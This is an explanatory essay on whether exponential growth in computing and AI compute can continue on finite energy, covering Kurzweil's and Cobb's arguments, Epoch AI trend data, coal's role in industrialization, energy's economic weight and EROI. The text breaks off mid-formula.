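# Can exponential growth in computing continue on finite energy and resources?

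## What does the argument from finite energy say, and what exactly is growing?

The amount of calculation that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about a century, doubling at roughly equal intervals. Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often extend this growth by a decade or more, because AI systems have improved as their developers used more computation to train them. Critics of such forecasts argue from finite energy that computing must stop growing when cheap energy runs short, because computers run on energy and most of the world's energy comes from fuels that will not last. The dispute is older than the present AI boom, and the two sides have often argued about different quantities.

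### The law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case that the growth will go on. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He put this down to feedback: engineers design each generation of computers with the help of the last one, so better machines bring faster improvement. In his simplest model, computer power V is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and that stock grows in proportion to the computer power available:

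V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially, and computer power grows with it. Kurzweil then multiplies the right side of the second equation by spending on computing, which has also grown exponentially. This makes the growth rate rise over time, and he calls the result a double exponential.

He does not think any one technology can keep this up, because each follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near some ceiling. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is by his count the fifth such curve in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one technology neared its ceiling, engineers moved to another, and together the S-curves form something close to a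 single long exponential. In a 2024 restatement, Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he put the gain in calculations per second per constant dollar since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold. That is 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months.

The equations do not include energy, but Kurzweil anticipated the objection. Sceptics often cite the rabbits that settlers brought to Australia, which multiplied exponentially until food and space ran out. In 2001 he replied that technology builds on its own earlier tools and on the variety of human ideas and markets, which have no such limit. He gave a fuller answer in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in a chapter reprinted in Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. There he grants that limits exist, but argues that computation needs so little matter and energy that the limits lie far beyond anything in his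 forecast. He also calculated that 0.03 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth would meet the world's projected energy needs in 2030, about 30 trillion watts.

### The reply from the energy side

Kurt Cobb, a freelance writer on energy and the environment, criticized this picture in *The singularity* (2008), an essay for the website Resilience. The title is Kurzweil's word for a coming period of technological change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. Cobb mainly argues that people confuse technology with the cheap energy that runs it. Without that energy, he says, most people could not use the machines, and society could not have built the infrastructure behind them or employed so many people to invent new ones.

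In Kurzweil's model, knowledge produces better computers, which produce more knowledge, with money as the only outside input. If Cobb is right, this loop has always depended on an energy surplus as well, which freed engineers from farm work and supplied their factories, and the loop would weaken as the surplus shrank. He notes that fossil fuels provided 86 per cent of the world's energy, that oil discoveries kept falling and that alternatives lagged far behind the need. He also borrows from Joseph Tainter, author of *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the idea that technology and social complexity bring diminishing returns.

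Some of his evidence is about technologies other than computing. Cars still ran on internal combustion engines after a hundred years, and fusion power had not arrived after fifty. These examples count against the claim that all technology accelerates, but computers kept doubling in power per dollar while car engines did not. *Expect exponential progress*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor from the same year, predicted that computing would improve another billionfold per dollar in 25 years, and that this growth would solve the energy problem rather than be limited by it. Neither writer gave a figure for how much energy computing uses.

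Applied to computing and set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Computing needs energy, both to run the machines and to make them.
2. Past growth in technology, computing included, drew on cheap fossil fuels.
3. Fossil fuels are finite, and each further unit costs more to obtain, in money and also in energy (the ratio of energy delivered to energy spent is the energy return on investment).
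4. No substitute can match them in cost, scale and speed of deployment.
5. So energy will become scarce and dear, and the curve of computing must bend.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which is a forecast about every other energy source, including solar power. The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the steps. Even if total energy supply shrank, computing would not have to shrink if operations per joule kept improving or computing could take a larger share of the remaining energy. That share is currently small. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts data centres at around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity use. Their owners can also pay high prices for energy. Ostrovsky (2026) points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that energy costs an AI company little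 compared with its chips.

### Three conclusions, three kinds of evidence

Writers who use this argument end up in at least three different places, sometimes within one essay.

The most modest conclusion, that growth in computing cannot be endless, does not depend on facts about oil. Starting from 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, six doublings in computing's use would take nearly all of it. We can build more power stations, but not endlessly on a finite planet. Efficiency also has a limit, at least for conventional computers, because erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat (the Landauer limit). Kurzweil accepts this conclusion, though he says of the limits that "they're not very limiting" in the chapter that Alan reprints.

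A much stronger conclusion is that depletion will end the growth within decades, as part of what some writers on peak oil call the great energy descent. Supporting it requires estimates, with dates, of how much fuel remains at what cost, how quickly other sources can expand, and how much computing people could still run on a smaller energy supply. Cobb's remark that fuels were heading toward depletion faster than anyone anticipated includes no such estimates.

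Another claim is that a shortage of power is slowing AI now. Delayed data centres, queues for grid connections, idle chips and rising prices would be evidence for this. Such a shortage can occur without fuel running out, because a company can wait years for a power line beside a full gas field. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity demand rose 17 per cent that year even as bottlenecks tightened, which is consistent with shortages slowing growth but hardly with their stopping it.

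Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, a two-year wait for an electrical transformer doesn't show that the world is running out of energy. And a data centre in Virginia that needs power next spring can't use the sunlight falling on the Sahara.

### Power, energy and the compute identity

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. The site's computing equipment has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. If the equipment ran at full capacity all year, it would use about 9 terawatt-hours of energy. Capacity is an upper bound on the power the equipment draws, and the figure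 excludes cooling.

The usual unit of compute, meaning the amount of calculation, is the FLOP: one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes around 10²⁶ of them, by Ostrovsky's estimate. Hardware efficiency links the two kinds of unit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to 1.4 trillion FLOP per second per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Since a watt is a joule per second, that is 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule. Hence a simple identity:

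compute per year = power × hardware efficiency × running time

Multiplying power (joules per second) by efficiency (FLOP per joule) and time (seconds) gives a total in FLOP, so the units are consistent. H100s drawing a gigawatt and running at peak speed for a full year (31.5 million seconds) would perform about 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, several hundred times what a frontier training run needs. Real sites perform far less computation, because under half of their power reaches the chips and the chips seldom run at peak speed.

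What an AI system can do also depends on software. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same result with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain from software.

Compute is the product of power and efficiency, so their growth factors multiply. If power doubles in a year and efficiency rises by 40 per cent, compute grows by 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times, and doubles about every eight months. Ten years at those rates would bring nearly 30,000 times as much compute. If power stayed flat and efficiency kept rising at the same rate, compute would still grow 29-fold in ten years. A cap on energy therefore stops one source of growth, but the others can continue, at least until they reach their own limits.

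### What is growing now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has estimated each factor. In the table, the growth of training compute comes from the group's *Trends in AI* (2026), and power and run length come from its *Power demands of frontier AI training*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in frontier training runs | 5× | 5.2 months |
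| Power drawn by frontier training runs | 2.2× | about 10 months |
| Hardware efficiency of leading chips | 1.4× | 2 years |
| Length of training runs | 1.26–1.5× | 1.7–3 years |
| Software (fall in compute needed for the same result) | 10× (80% range 2–50×) | about 4 months |

Multiplying the growth rates of power, efficiency and run length gives between 3.9 and 4.6, slightly below 5 but close, given how rough the numbers are. Data centers provide a cleaner check. According to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity doubles every ten months. Computing capacity is therefore growing 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, so operations per joule must have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, as the chip data also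 suggest.

Not all of these factors can keep growing, and run length will be among the first to slow. Many training runs already last more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects growth in their length to slow to 10–20 per cent a year because developers do not want to wait. Keeping training compute on trend would then require more power. The group forecasts runs of 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, but does not claim that anyone can supply that much power. For the whole stock of computers, the time factor is limited because no machine can run more than 365 days a year.

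The software figure is by far the least certain. The post behind it lists estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year and says its best guess might change from one morning to the next. It also says that some software gains appear only at larger scales of compute. If so, the factors are not independent, and a stall in power would slow software gains too. Still, the gains are visible outside training. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying compute grew 2.6 times.

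Measuring the same growth in money gives a similar result. By Epoch AI's figures, training costs have risen 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times, which together make compute grow 5.2 times a year. Kurzweil's curve tracks computation per dollar, which for AI chips now doubles every 1.7 years. That is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, and there is no sign of a double exponential. Most of the recent growth in AI compute has come from more chips, more money and more electricity. For instance, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, and that, with better hardware, its compute grew roughly fourfold a year. Cobb's objection applies far more strongly to this kind of growth than to the growth Kurzweil described.

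### Why "every exponential ends" gives no date

The physicist Theodore Modis has pressed the S-curve against Kurzweil harder than most. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, in which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains. Its solution is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint the curve is practically an exponential. When it has covered a fraction p of the way to the ceiling, the matching exponential stands higher by p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 15 per cent, which Modis takes as the point where nobody could mistake one curve for the other. By then fewer than three doublings remain.

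Epoch AI estimates that its figures for a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Logistic growth falls that far below an exponential trend only when it reaches 29 per cent of its ceiling, so a single estimate might show no slowdown with fewer than two doublings left. This should worry optimists, but people who predict the end of growth can't locate the ceiling from the trend either. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is compatible with a ceiling four times higher or a million times higher, and the only way to tell which is to study whatever sets the ceiling.

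Forecasters who use a growth curve to predict when growth will end have a poor record. Early estimates had Moore's law ending in 2002, and by 2005 Intel had moved the date to 2022. Modis himself wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans are online today. He had fitted his curve to the people who were connected at the time, and prices, phones and habits later changed.

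People often raise a ceiling on growth or avoid it by switching to another technology, as in Kurzweil's chain of technologies. In *There will be no singularity* (2011), Modis answers that growth slows between successive S-curves, and that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve that also levels off. The slow stretches are real but have lately been short. Chip performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. His point about the larger curve is harder to rebut, since four or five successful switches do not guarantee another, but it includes no date for the leveling off.

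The faster something grows, the sooner it reaches a raised limit. Raising any limit tenfold allows 3.3 more doublings. World electricity demand, growing at the 3 per cent a year that the IEA reports, would take 78 years to double that many times. The power used for frontier AI training, at its present growth rate, would take about three years.

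## How far did past economic growth depend on fossil fuels?

Cobb's objection to Kurzweil depends on the historical claim that cheap fossil fuels caused much of the growth that people credit to technology. Nobody disputes that Britain industrialized on coal, that most other rich countries followed, or that oil and gas joined coal in the twentieth century. But economies could have used these fuels heavily and still been able to grow without them, though more slowly. Economic historians have argued for decades about how much slower that growth would have been. Economists also disagree about how much output an economy loses when it has less energy.

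### The economy before coal

The historian Tony Wrigley made the best-known case that growth depended on coal. In an essay for VoxEU, he starts with Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who lived through the early Industrial Revolution but still thought that growth would have to stop. They reasoned that labour and capital could increase but land could not, and that almost every raw material came from the land.

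Wrigley restates their argument in terms of energy. In what he calls an organic economy, people got nearly all their energy from each year's plant growth. Food and fodder powered human and animal muscles, and firewood provided heat, including for smelting ore. Plants capture less than half a per cent of the energy in sunlight, so the amount of land limited energy use. A country that wanted more iron had to grow more wood, which left less land for grain or sheep.

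Coal is a stock and not a flow, as Wrigley puts it in *The Path to Sustained Growth*. Plants had stored its energy over geological time, and miners could take it out as fast as they could dig. His figures for England and Wales give the scale of the change, in petajoules (10¹⁵ joules) a year:

| Decade | People and draught animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
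| 1561–70 | 36 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 65 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 60 | 22 | 2 | 84 | 169 | 50% |
| 1800–09 | 76 | 19 | 14 | 409 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 118 | 2 | 26 | 1,689 | 1,835 | 92% |

*The Path to Sustained Growth* also gives a rough estimate of the most energy that plants could have supplied. The sunlight that falls on England and Wales in a year carries as much energy as 16 billion tons of coal, and plants that captured 0.35 per cent of it would store the equivalent of 56 million tons. At 29.5 gigajoules a tonne, coal use in the 1850s comes to about 57 million tonnes a year. By then the country was getting as much energy from coal as all its plants could have captured. Wrigley thinks the practical limit on energy from plants was far lower.

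Even if woodland for charcoal had covered half of Britain, the country could have made at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year, according to an overview by the Economics Observatory. It made 2.5 million tonnes in 1850.

England's coal use began to grow long before the factories. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* estimates that it rose by about 1.7 per cent a year between 1560 and 1800. Coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century. At first people burned it only for heat, in homes, salt pans and dye vats. Muscles did most mechanical work until engineers developed a steam engine good enough to turn heat into motion. By 1870 steam engines were doing the work of 43 million labourers, more than the country's population.

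In an essay for VoxEU, the economic historian Robert Allen also gives coal a central role, but for a different reason. He explains that London's growth made wood scarce, and by the end of the sixteenth century firewood and charcoal cost twice as much as coal per unit of energy. Trade meanwhile pushed British wages above those almost anywhere else. Machines that replaced workers with capital and coal were therefore profitable in Britain but hardly anywhere else. The French government had a spinning jenny by 1771 and promoted it, but by the late 1780s French spinners used 900 jennies, while English spinners used more than 20,000. The French state also backed an ironworks in Burgundy with English-style coke furnaces and experienced English engineers, but the ironworks failed because coal was too expensive there.

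In Allen's account, cheap energy determined where the steam engine began, and greater efficiency later let it spread. Engineers cut the coal an engine burned per horsepower-hour from 45 pounds in the early eighteenth century to 2 pounds in the mid-nineteenth, which made engines worth buying in countries where coal was expensive.

In *Power to the People* (2013), Astrid Kander, Paolo Malanima and Paul Warde compiled energy use for eight European countries, including food, fodder and firewood as well as modern fuels. They regard coal as necessary for the first wave of industrial growth, since no organic source could have expanded so far. But with the traditional sources included, most of the countries used less and less energy per unit of output over the long run. The main exception was nineteenth-century Britain, which had abundant coal. Statistics that begin with coal miss this decline because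 they count a switch from firewood to coal as entirely new energy use.

Biophysical economists, who study the economy as a physical system, go further than any of these historians. *Long-term estimates of the energy-return-on-investment (EROI) of coal, oil, and gas* (2017), by Court and Fizaine, summarizes their view that industrial societies depended on fuels that returned far more energy than it took to extract them, and that this return has fallen for oil and gas.

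### Britain without coal

In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007), Gregory Clark and David Jacks used records of coal rents, coal prices and firewood prices to estimate how much Britain gained economically from its coal. They set out the calculations at length in an earlier draft, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*.

The rents that mine operators paid to landowners suggest that the landowners did not expect coal to become scarce. An owner who expected scarcity would have left the coal in the ground unless someone offered a high rent at once. In a simulation of a coalfield with steeply rising extraction costs, rents in the 1740s come to 42 per cent of the price of coal at Newcastle. In more than 200 real leases from the north-east, rents averaged about 10 per cent. An alliance of coal producers even paid £300 a year for 42 years to keep one colliery near the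 Tyne closed, which would have been unnecessary if its coal had been about to become much more valuable, because the owner would have chosen to wait.

Clark and Jacks then asked what Britain would have lost if its coal had lain in Ireland or the Netherlands. Rents to coal owners were only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of national income. Shipping every ton across the sea would have cost another 3.9 per cent of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces). By comparison, they estimate that without textile innovations, output per head in the 1860s would have been at least 23 per cent lower.

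Clark and Jacks's boldest case is a Europe with no coal at all. In the 1860s English households burned about 22 million tons a year, and replacing that with English firewood would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all the country's farmland. Clark and Jacks therefore assume that Britain would have imported wood from the Baltic, at a cost of up to 2 per cent of GDP for households and at least 4 per cent more for industry. They admit that this last calculation is speculative, and the quantities of wood are hard to believe. Households used only about a third of the coal, and replacing all of it at the same yield would have taken more than 70 million acres of managed woodland, over twice the area of England. British coal output then nearly tripled again by 1913. Their estimate is plausible for the 1820s, but much less so for the end of the century.

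Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks that industrialization depended on knowledge more than on coal. In his view, scarcity influences what people invent but is not why they start inventing, and without coal they would have used the same ingenuity to replace it. Water power, peat and wood were available, and engineers were still improving water wheels well into the nineteenth century. Mokyr also examined Ireland, which had to import its coal and paid two to two and a half times the British price. As Fernihough and O'Rourke report in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2014), he calculated that fuel made up at most 4 per cent of costs outside metalworking, so lower Irish wages should have more than offset the higher price of coal. He concludes that coal cannot be the reason Ireland did not industrialize.

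Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, tested several explanations against the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, and distance to coal explained little. This seems to conflict with Allen's theory, which depends on high wages, though he compares Britain with other countries and they compare counties within England. The 2020 working paper of the same title concentrates on textiles, whose early machines did not depend on coal for power. However, many of the skilled mechanics were metalworkers, who needed cheap heat, so coal may have mattered in a way that distance to coal does not measure. Tepper and Borowiecki estimated how fast Britain's population could grow without becoming poorer. They attributed most of the rise in that rate to better technology and the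 move out of farming, with a minor role for coal.

### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke ran the most direct statistical test. Regional income data do not go back far enough, so they used the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900 and measured the distance from each to the nearest of 124 coalfields. If coal mattered because of steam engines and coke furnaces, cities near coal should have pulled ahead after those inventions and not before. In simplified form, their model is

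ln(population) = city effect + year effect + β × ln(closeness to coal) × (1 after the start date, 0 before) + controls

The city effect accounts for permanent differences between cities, such as whether a city is a capital, and the year effect accounts for growth common to all cities. The controls cover soil, terrain, rivers, coasts and changing national borders. After these adjustments, β is the extra growth that came with being close to coal once the new technology existed.

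People may also have looked for coal mainly near big cities, so Fernihough and O'Rourke repeated the test with distance to rock from the Carboniferous period, which often contains coal and formed long before cities existed. Closeness to coal made no difference in the earlier centuries but began to matter after 1750. When they left out the United Kingdom, it began to matter about a century later, as one would expect if the inventions spread from Britain. They attribute over 60 per cent of the growth in city populations between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technology.

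The timing is strong evidence that coal shaped where industry went, but the 60 per cent figure is less certain. A city near coal can grow by drawing people from other places, so growth in a city such as Manchester does not always mean growth for Europe as a whole. The figure also depends on a choice of scale. Fernihough and O'Rourke measured closeness by dividing 10,000 by the distance in kilometres, which in effect compares every city with an imaginary one 10,000 kilometres from any coal. Comparing a city 50 kilometres from a coalfield with one 1,000 kilometres away instead would cut the estimated effect by more than two-fifths, without changing their β.

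Much of the historians' disagreement comes from looking at different dates. In 1800 steam supplied 35,000 of Britain's 170,000 industrial horsepower, and by 1870 it supplied 2.06 million of 2.3 million. The sceptics have the better evidence on how the Industrial Revolution started, but Wrigley's case is stronger on why growth did not then run into the limits of the land, the question he thought historians had neglected.

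### How much is energy worth to an economy?

Clark and Jacks get small losses because energy was a small part of costs. Economists often apply the same reasoning to modern economies. Suppose a firm produces output Y from capital, labour and energy E, sells it at price p and pays q for each unit of energy. It will buy energy until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which means p × ∂Y/∂E = q. Multiplying both sides by E/(pY) gives

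(∂Y/∂E) × (E/Y) = qE/(pY)

Under the cost-share rule, the output elasticity of energy equals energy's share of the value of output. This elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when energy use rises by 1 per cent. If energy costs 7 per cent of output, 1 per cent more energy adds only 0.07 per cent to output. Energy costs in modern economies are usually between 5 and 10 per cent of output, so the rule attributes most growth to capital, labour and an unexplained remainder that economists call technical progress.

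An input can be cheap and still be indispensable. Between 1875 and 1884, British cotton mills burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, but coal was a small part of their costs because it was so plentiful. The rule that an input's share of costs measures its contribution to output applies to small changes at current prices. It also assumes that firms can freely substitute labour and capital for energy, which is often impossible with existing machines.

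Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr dropped the rule altogether. In work that led to their book *The Economic Growth Engine* (2009), they measured energy as useful work U, the heat, motion and light that people actually get from fuel after the losses in engines and furnaces. They then fitted a production function that the physicist Reiner Kümmel had devised:

Y = U × exp[a(2 − (L + U)/K) + ab(L/U − 1)]

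K is capital, L is labour, U is useful work, and each is an index relative to a base year. The constants a and b are fitted to historical data. The elasticity of useful work is 1 − aU/K − abL/U, which does not depend on energy prices. Models of this kind commonly give energy an elasticity of around a half, several times its cost share. Ayres and Warr used this function to reproduce the growth of the American economy from 1900 to the mid-1970s with almost no unexplained remainder.

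The model fits impressively well, but the fit is weaker evidence that useful work drove growth than it seems. Useful work rises when engineers build a better turbine, so the model counts a good deal of technical progress as energy. Useful work and output also rose together for most of the century, so a close fit doesn't show which drove the other. After the mid-1970s, as computers spread, the economy grew faster than the model predicts.

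David Stern and Astrid Kander accommodated both views by letting the importance of energy vary with its scarcity in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (2011). Using Swedish data, they estimated an elasticity of substitution below one between energy and the other inputs, which means that people can replace energy with labour and machines, but with growing difficulty. Scarce energy therefore holds back the whole economy, but adding more has little effect once energy is abundant. They found that the expansion of energy was a major cause of Swedish growth until about 1950, after which technology that made workers more productive became more important. In a later paper, *Economic growth and the transition from traditional to modern energy in Sweden*, Kander and Stern found that modern fuels began to contribute much more than traditional ones in about 1890.

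Suppose an economy loses 10 per cent of its energy while its capital and labour stay the same. Under the cost-share rule, with energy at 7 per cent of output, output falls to 0.9^0.07 = 0.993 of its old level, a loss of 0.7 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, output falls to 0.9^0.5 = 0.949, a loss of 5.1 per cent. In an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the American one, the first loss is roughly $220 billion a year and the second $1.5 trillion.

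A version of Stern and Kander's model can imply that output depends heavily on energy or only slightly. The elasticity of substitution is set here at one half to keep the arithmetic simple. If energy starts with a share s of costs and its use falls to a fraction e of its previous level, output falls to 1/(1 − s + s/e) of its previous level.

| Assumption | Output lost if energy falls 10% | Output lost if energy falls 50% |
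|---|---|---|
| Cost-share rule, energy 7% of output | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Elasticity of 0.5, as in useful-work models | 5.1% | 29% |
| Limited substitution, energy 7% of costs | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Limited substitution, energy 50% of costs | 5.3% | 33% |

When energy is cheap and the loss is small, an economy behaves almost as the cost-share rule predicts. If energy accounts for half of all costs, as it might in a society that spends most of its income on food, fodder and firewood, the same equation gives a loss as large as in the useful-work models.

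Germany provided a rough test in 2022, when Russia cut off most of its gas. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann reported in a later study that German gas use fell by about a fifth without the collapse that some industrial leaders had predicted. Firms switched fuels, and some chemical companies imported products such as ammonia instead of making them. This fits the cost-share view better. But gas is only one of several fuels, and Germany could import energy-intensive goods because other countries still had the energy to make them. The world as a whole could not make up for an energy shortage with imports.

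### Has growth separated from energy use?

If energy drove growth as strongly as the useful-work models suggest, it should be hard for economies to grow without using more energy. Economists call it relative decoupling when output grows faster than energy use, and absolute decoupling when output grows while energy use falls.

Relative decoupling, in which energy use grows more slowly than the economy, is common. Zsuzsanna Csereklyei, Mar Rubio-Varas and David Stern, in *Energy and Economic Growth* (2016), compared 99 countries between 1971 and 2010 and found that where income per person was 1 per cent higher, energy use per person was about 0.7 per cent higher. The ratio was similar for the world as a whole in 2024, when the economy grew by 3.2 per cent and energy demand by 2.2 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency estimated that energy use per unit of output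 fell by about 1 per cent that year and 1.8 per cent in 2025, compared with roughly 2 per cent a year in the 2010s.

Energy use still grows exponentially at an elasticity of 0.7. If output grows by 3 per cent a year, energy use grows by 2.1 per cent and doubles every 33 years, instead of every 23 years as it would at 3 per cent.

Some rich countries have grown without using more energy. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, although its economy is more than 60 per cent larger. British energy use has fallen by around 30 per cent since 2000, while output has grown by roughly 40 per cent. Part of the British fall comes from importing steel, chemicals and other goods that take a lot of energy to make, so the energy needed for what Britain consumes has fallen less than national statistics suggest.

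The largest review of this research, by Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2020), covered 835 studies of decoupling. It found that output often grew faster than material use or carbon dioxide emissions (relative decoupling), but lasting absolute decoupling, in which output grows while resource use or emissions fall, was rare. The review did not often find even relative decoupling for useful exergy, which is close to what Ayres and Warr call useful work. Countries had mostly saved primary energy (fuel and other energy as it comes from nature) by converting a larger share of it into useful heat and motion. Physics limits how large that share can become, which is one reason the physicist Tom Murphy argues that economic value cannot outgrow energy forever.

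These correlations don't show whether energy use drives growth or growth drives energy use. Richer people buy cars and heat larger homes, so growth raises energy use even if energy does nothing for growth. Economists have tried to separate the two effects with Granger tests, which check whether past energy use improves a forecast of output based on past output alone. John Kraft and Arthur Kraft began this line of work in 1978, when they found that American output predicted energy use but energy use didn't predict output. Hundreds of tests have followed, with conflicting results. Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern pooled many of them in 2014 and found no reliable effect in the literature as a whole. The one robust result was that output predicted energy use in studies that accounted for energy prices.

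Even a clear result from a Granger test would show that energy use helps predict growth, not that it causes it. Christmas cards would pass the same test because people send them before Christmas. The tests also rely mostly on data from after the Second World War, when few economies lost much of their energy supply for long. Cuba did after 1990, when cheap Soviet oil stopped coming, and its output fell by about a third. But Cuba lost its main trading partner at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to oil. If Stern and Kander are right, data from a period of abundance will make energy look less important than it would be in a shortage.

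### Computing in this history

Computing developed during that abundance, but its growth owed little to increases in the energy supply. World energy use has doubled about three times since 1939, compared with 56 doublings of computation per dollar by Kurzweil's count. Nearly all the gain came from making each operation cheaper and smaller. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose by 6 per cent.

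Wrigley's evidence supports Cobb's point that technology needs an energy surplus, so computing needs a society above some level of energy use. It does not follow that computing needs energy use to keep growing, or that the energy must come from fossil fuels. British coal use has fallen by well over 90% since the 1950s without a return to charcoal.

The history is a weaker guide to AI, because developers now increase power use as well as efficiency. The cost-share rule suggests that they could tolerate higher electricity prices, since energy is a small part of their spending, but a physical shortage would affect them very differently. A textile mill without coal could move to a river and use water power, but chips cannot run without electricity, and a company cannot make up for missing megawatts by hiring more people. In a data centre that already has its chips, losing 10 per cent of the power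 would cut computing by close to 10 per cent, however little the electricity costs.

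## What is energy return on investment, and is it falling?

Energy return on investment (EROI) is the ratio of the energy delivered to the energy used to obtain it. The argument from finite energy does not require fossil fuels to run out. Its third step is that each further unit of energy takes more energy to obtain, which lowers EROI and leaves less energy for everything else, including computing.

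The ecologist Charles Hall got the idea from studying fish. In the 2013 Scientific American interview *Will Fossil Fuels Be Able to Maintain Economic Growth?*, he recalls that fish migrating up a stream in North Carolina gained at least four calories for each calorie they used on the journey. He later applied the same calculation to oil, found that the return was falling, and concluded that American economic growth might already have stopped.

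### From EROI to net energy

Suppose a source delivers an amount of energy E_out, and people spend E_in to find, extract and process it. Then

EROI = E_out / E_in

The rest of society can use only the net energy, E_out − E_in. As a share of the output, this is

(E_out − E_in) / E_out = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Share left for society | Output needed for 100 units of net energy |
|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 99% | 101 |
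| 30:1 | 97% | 103 |
| 20:1 | 95% | 105 |
| 10:1 | 90% | 111 |
| 6:1 | 83% | 120 |
| 5:1 | 80% | 125 |
| 3:1 | 67% | 150 |
| 1.1:1 | 9% | 1,100 |

When EROI falls from 100 to 20, society loses 4 of every 100 units of energy produced, and producers can make up the loss by raising output about 4 per cent. When it falls from 5 to 3, they have to raise output by 20 per cent. Researchers call this steep decline in net energy at low EROI the net energy cliff. *Energy, EROI and quality of life* (Lambert, Hall and colleagues, 2014) suggests that oil, gas and coal probably once returned between 30 and 100 times the energy invested, so people had little reason to care about the ratio.

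### The same fuel at three stages

A fuel's EROI depends on where one measures the energy. Primary energy is the crude oil at the well or the coal at the mine mouth. Final energy is what reaches the customer, such as petrol or electricity. Useful energy is the motion, heat or light that the customer's machines produce from it. Refineries, power stations and pipelines use or lose energy, so the return shrinks at each stage.

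The EROI of fossil fuels is much lower when measured at the customer than at the well. In 2019 Paul Brockway and colleagues estimated that it was about 30:1 worldwide for primary energy but only about 6:1 for final energy, as summarized by Dupont, Germain and Jeanmart in *Estimate of the societal Energy Return on Investment (EROI)*. The energy used to supply the fuel is therefore about 3 per cent of output at the well and 17 per cent by the time the fuel reaches the customer.

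For a long time, researchers had good data for oil and gas only at the well, but they measured solar and wind power as electricity. Hall, Lambert and Balogh (2014), in *EROI of different fuels and the implications for society*, concluded that most alternatives had substantially lower returns than conventional fossil fuels. Much of that gap comes from comparing crude oil, which must be refined before it can fuel a car, with ready-to-use electricity. Court and Fizaine (2023), in *EROI minimum et croissance économique*, object to such comparisons, although their own earlier work also dealt with fuels at the primary stage.

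Mixing the stages can also distort the trend. In *Fossil fuels offer a poor return on energy investment*, the University of Leeds press release for Brockway's paper, a researcher is quoted as saying that the return for finished fuels fell by roughly 23 per cent over 16 years, but that was the fall at the primary stage. According to Court and Fizaine's summary, the return for finished fuels fell by 10 per cent, from 6 to 5.4, between 1995 and 2011.

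Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, took the measurement to the last stage. They combined the International Energy Agency's energy balances with data on supply chains and on the efficiency of engines, boilers and other devices. If η is the fraction of delivered energy that these devices turn into useful energy, then

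useful-stage EROI = η × final-stage EROI

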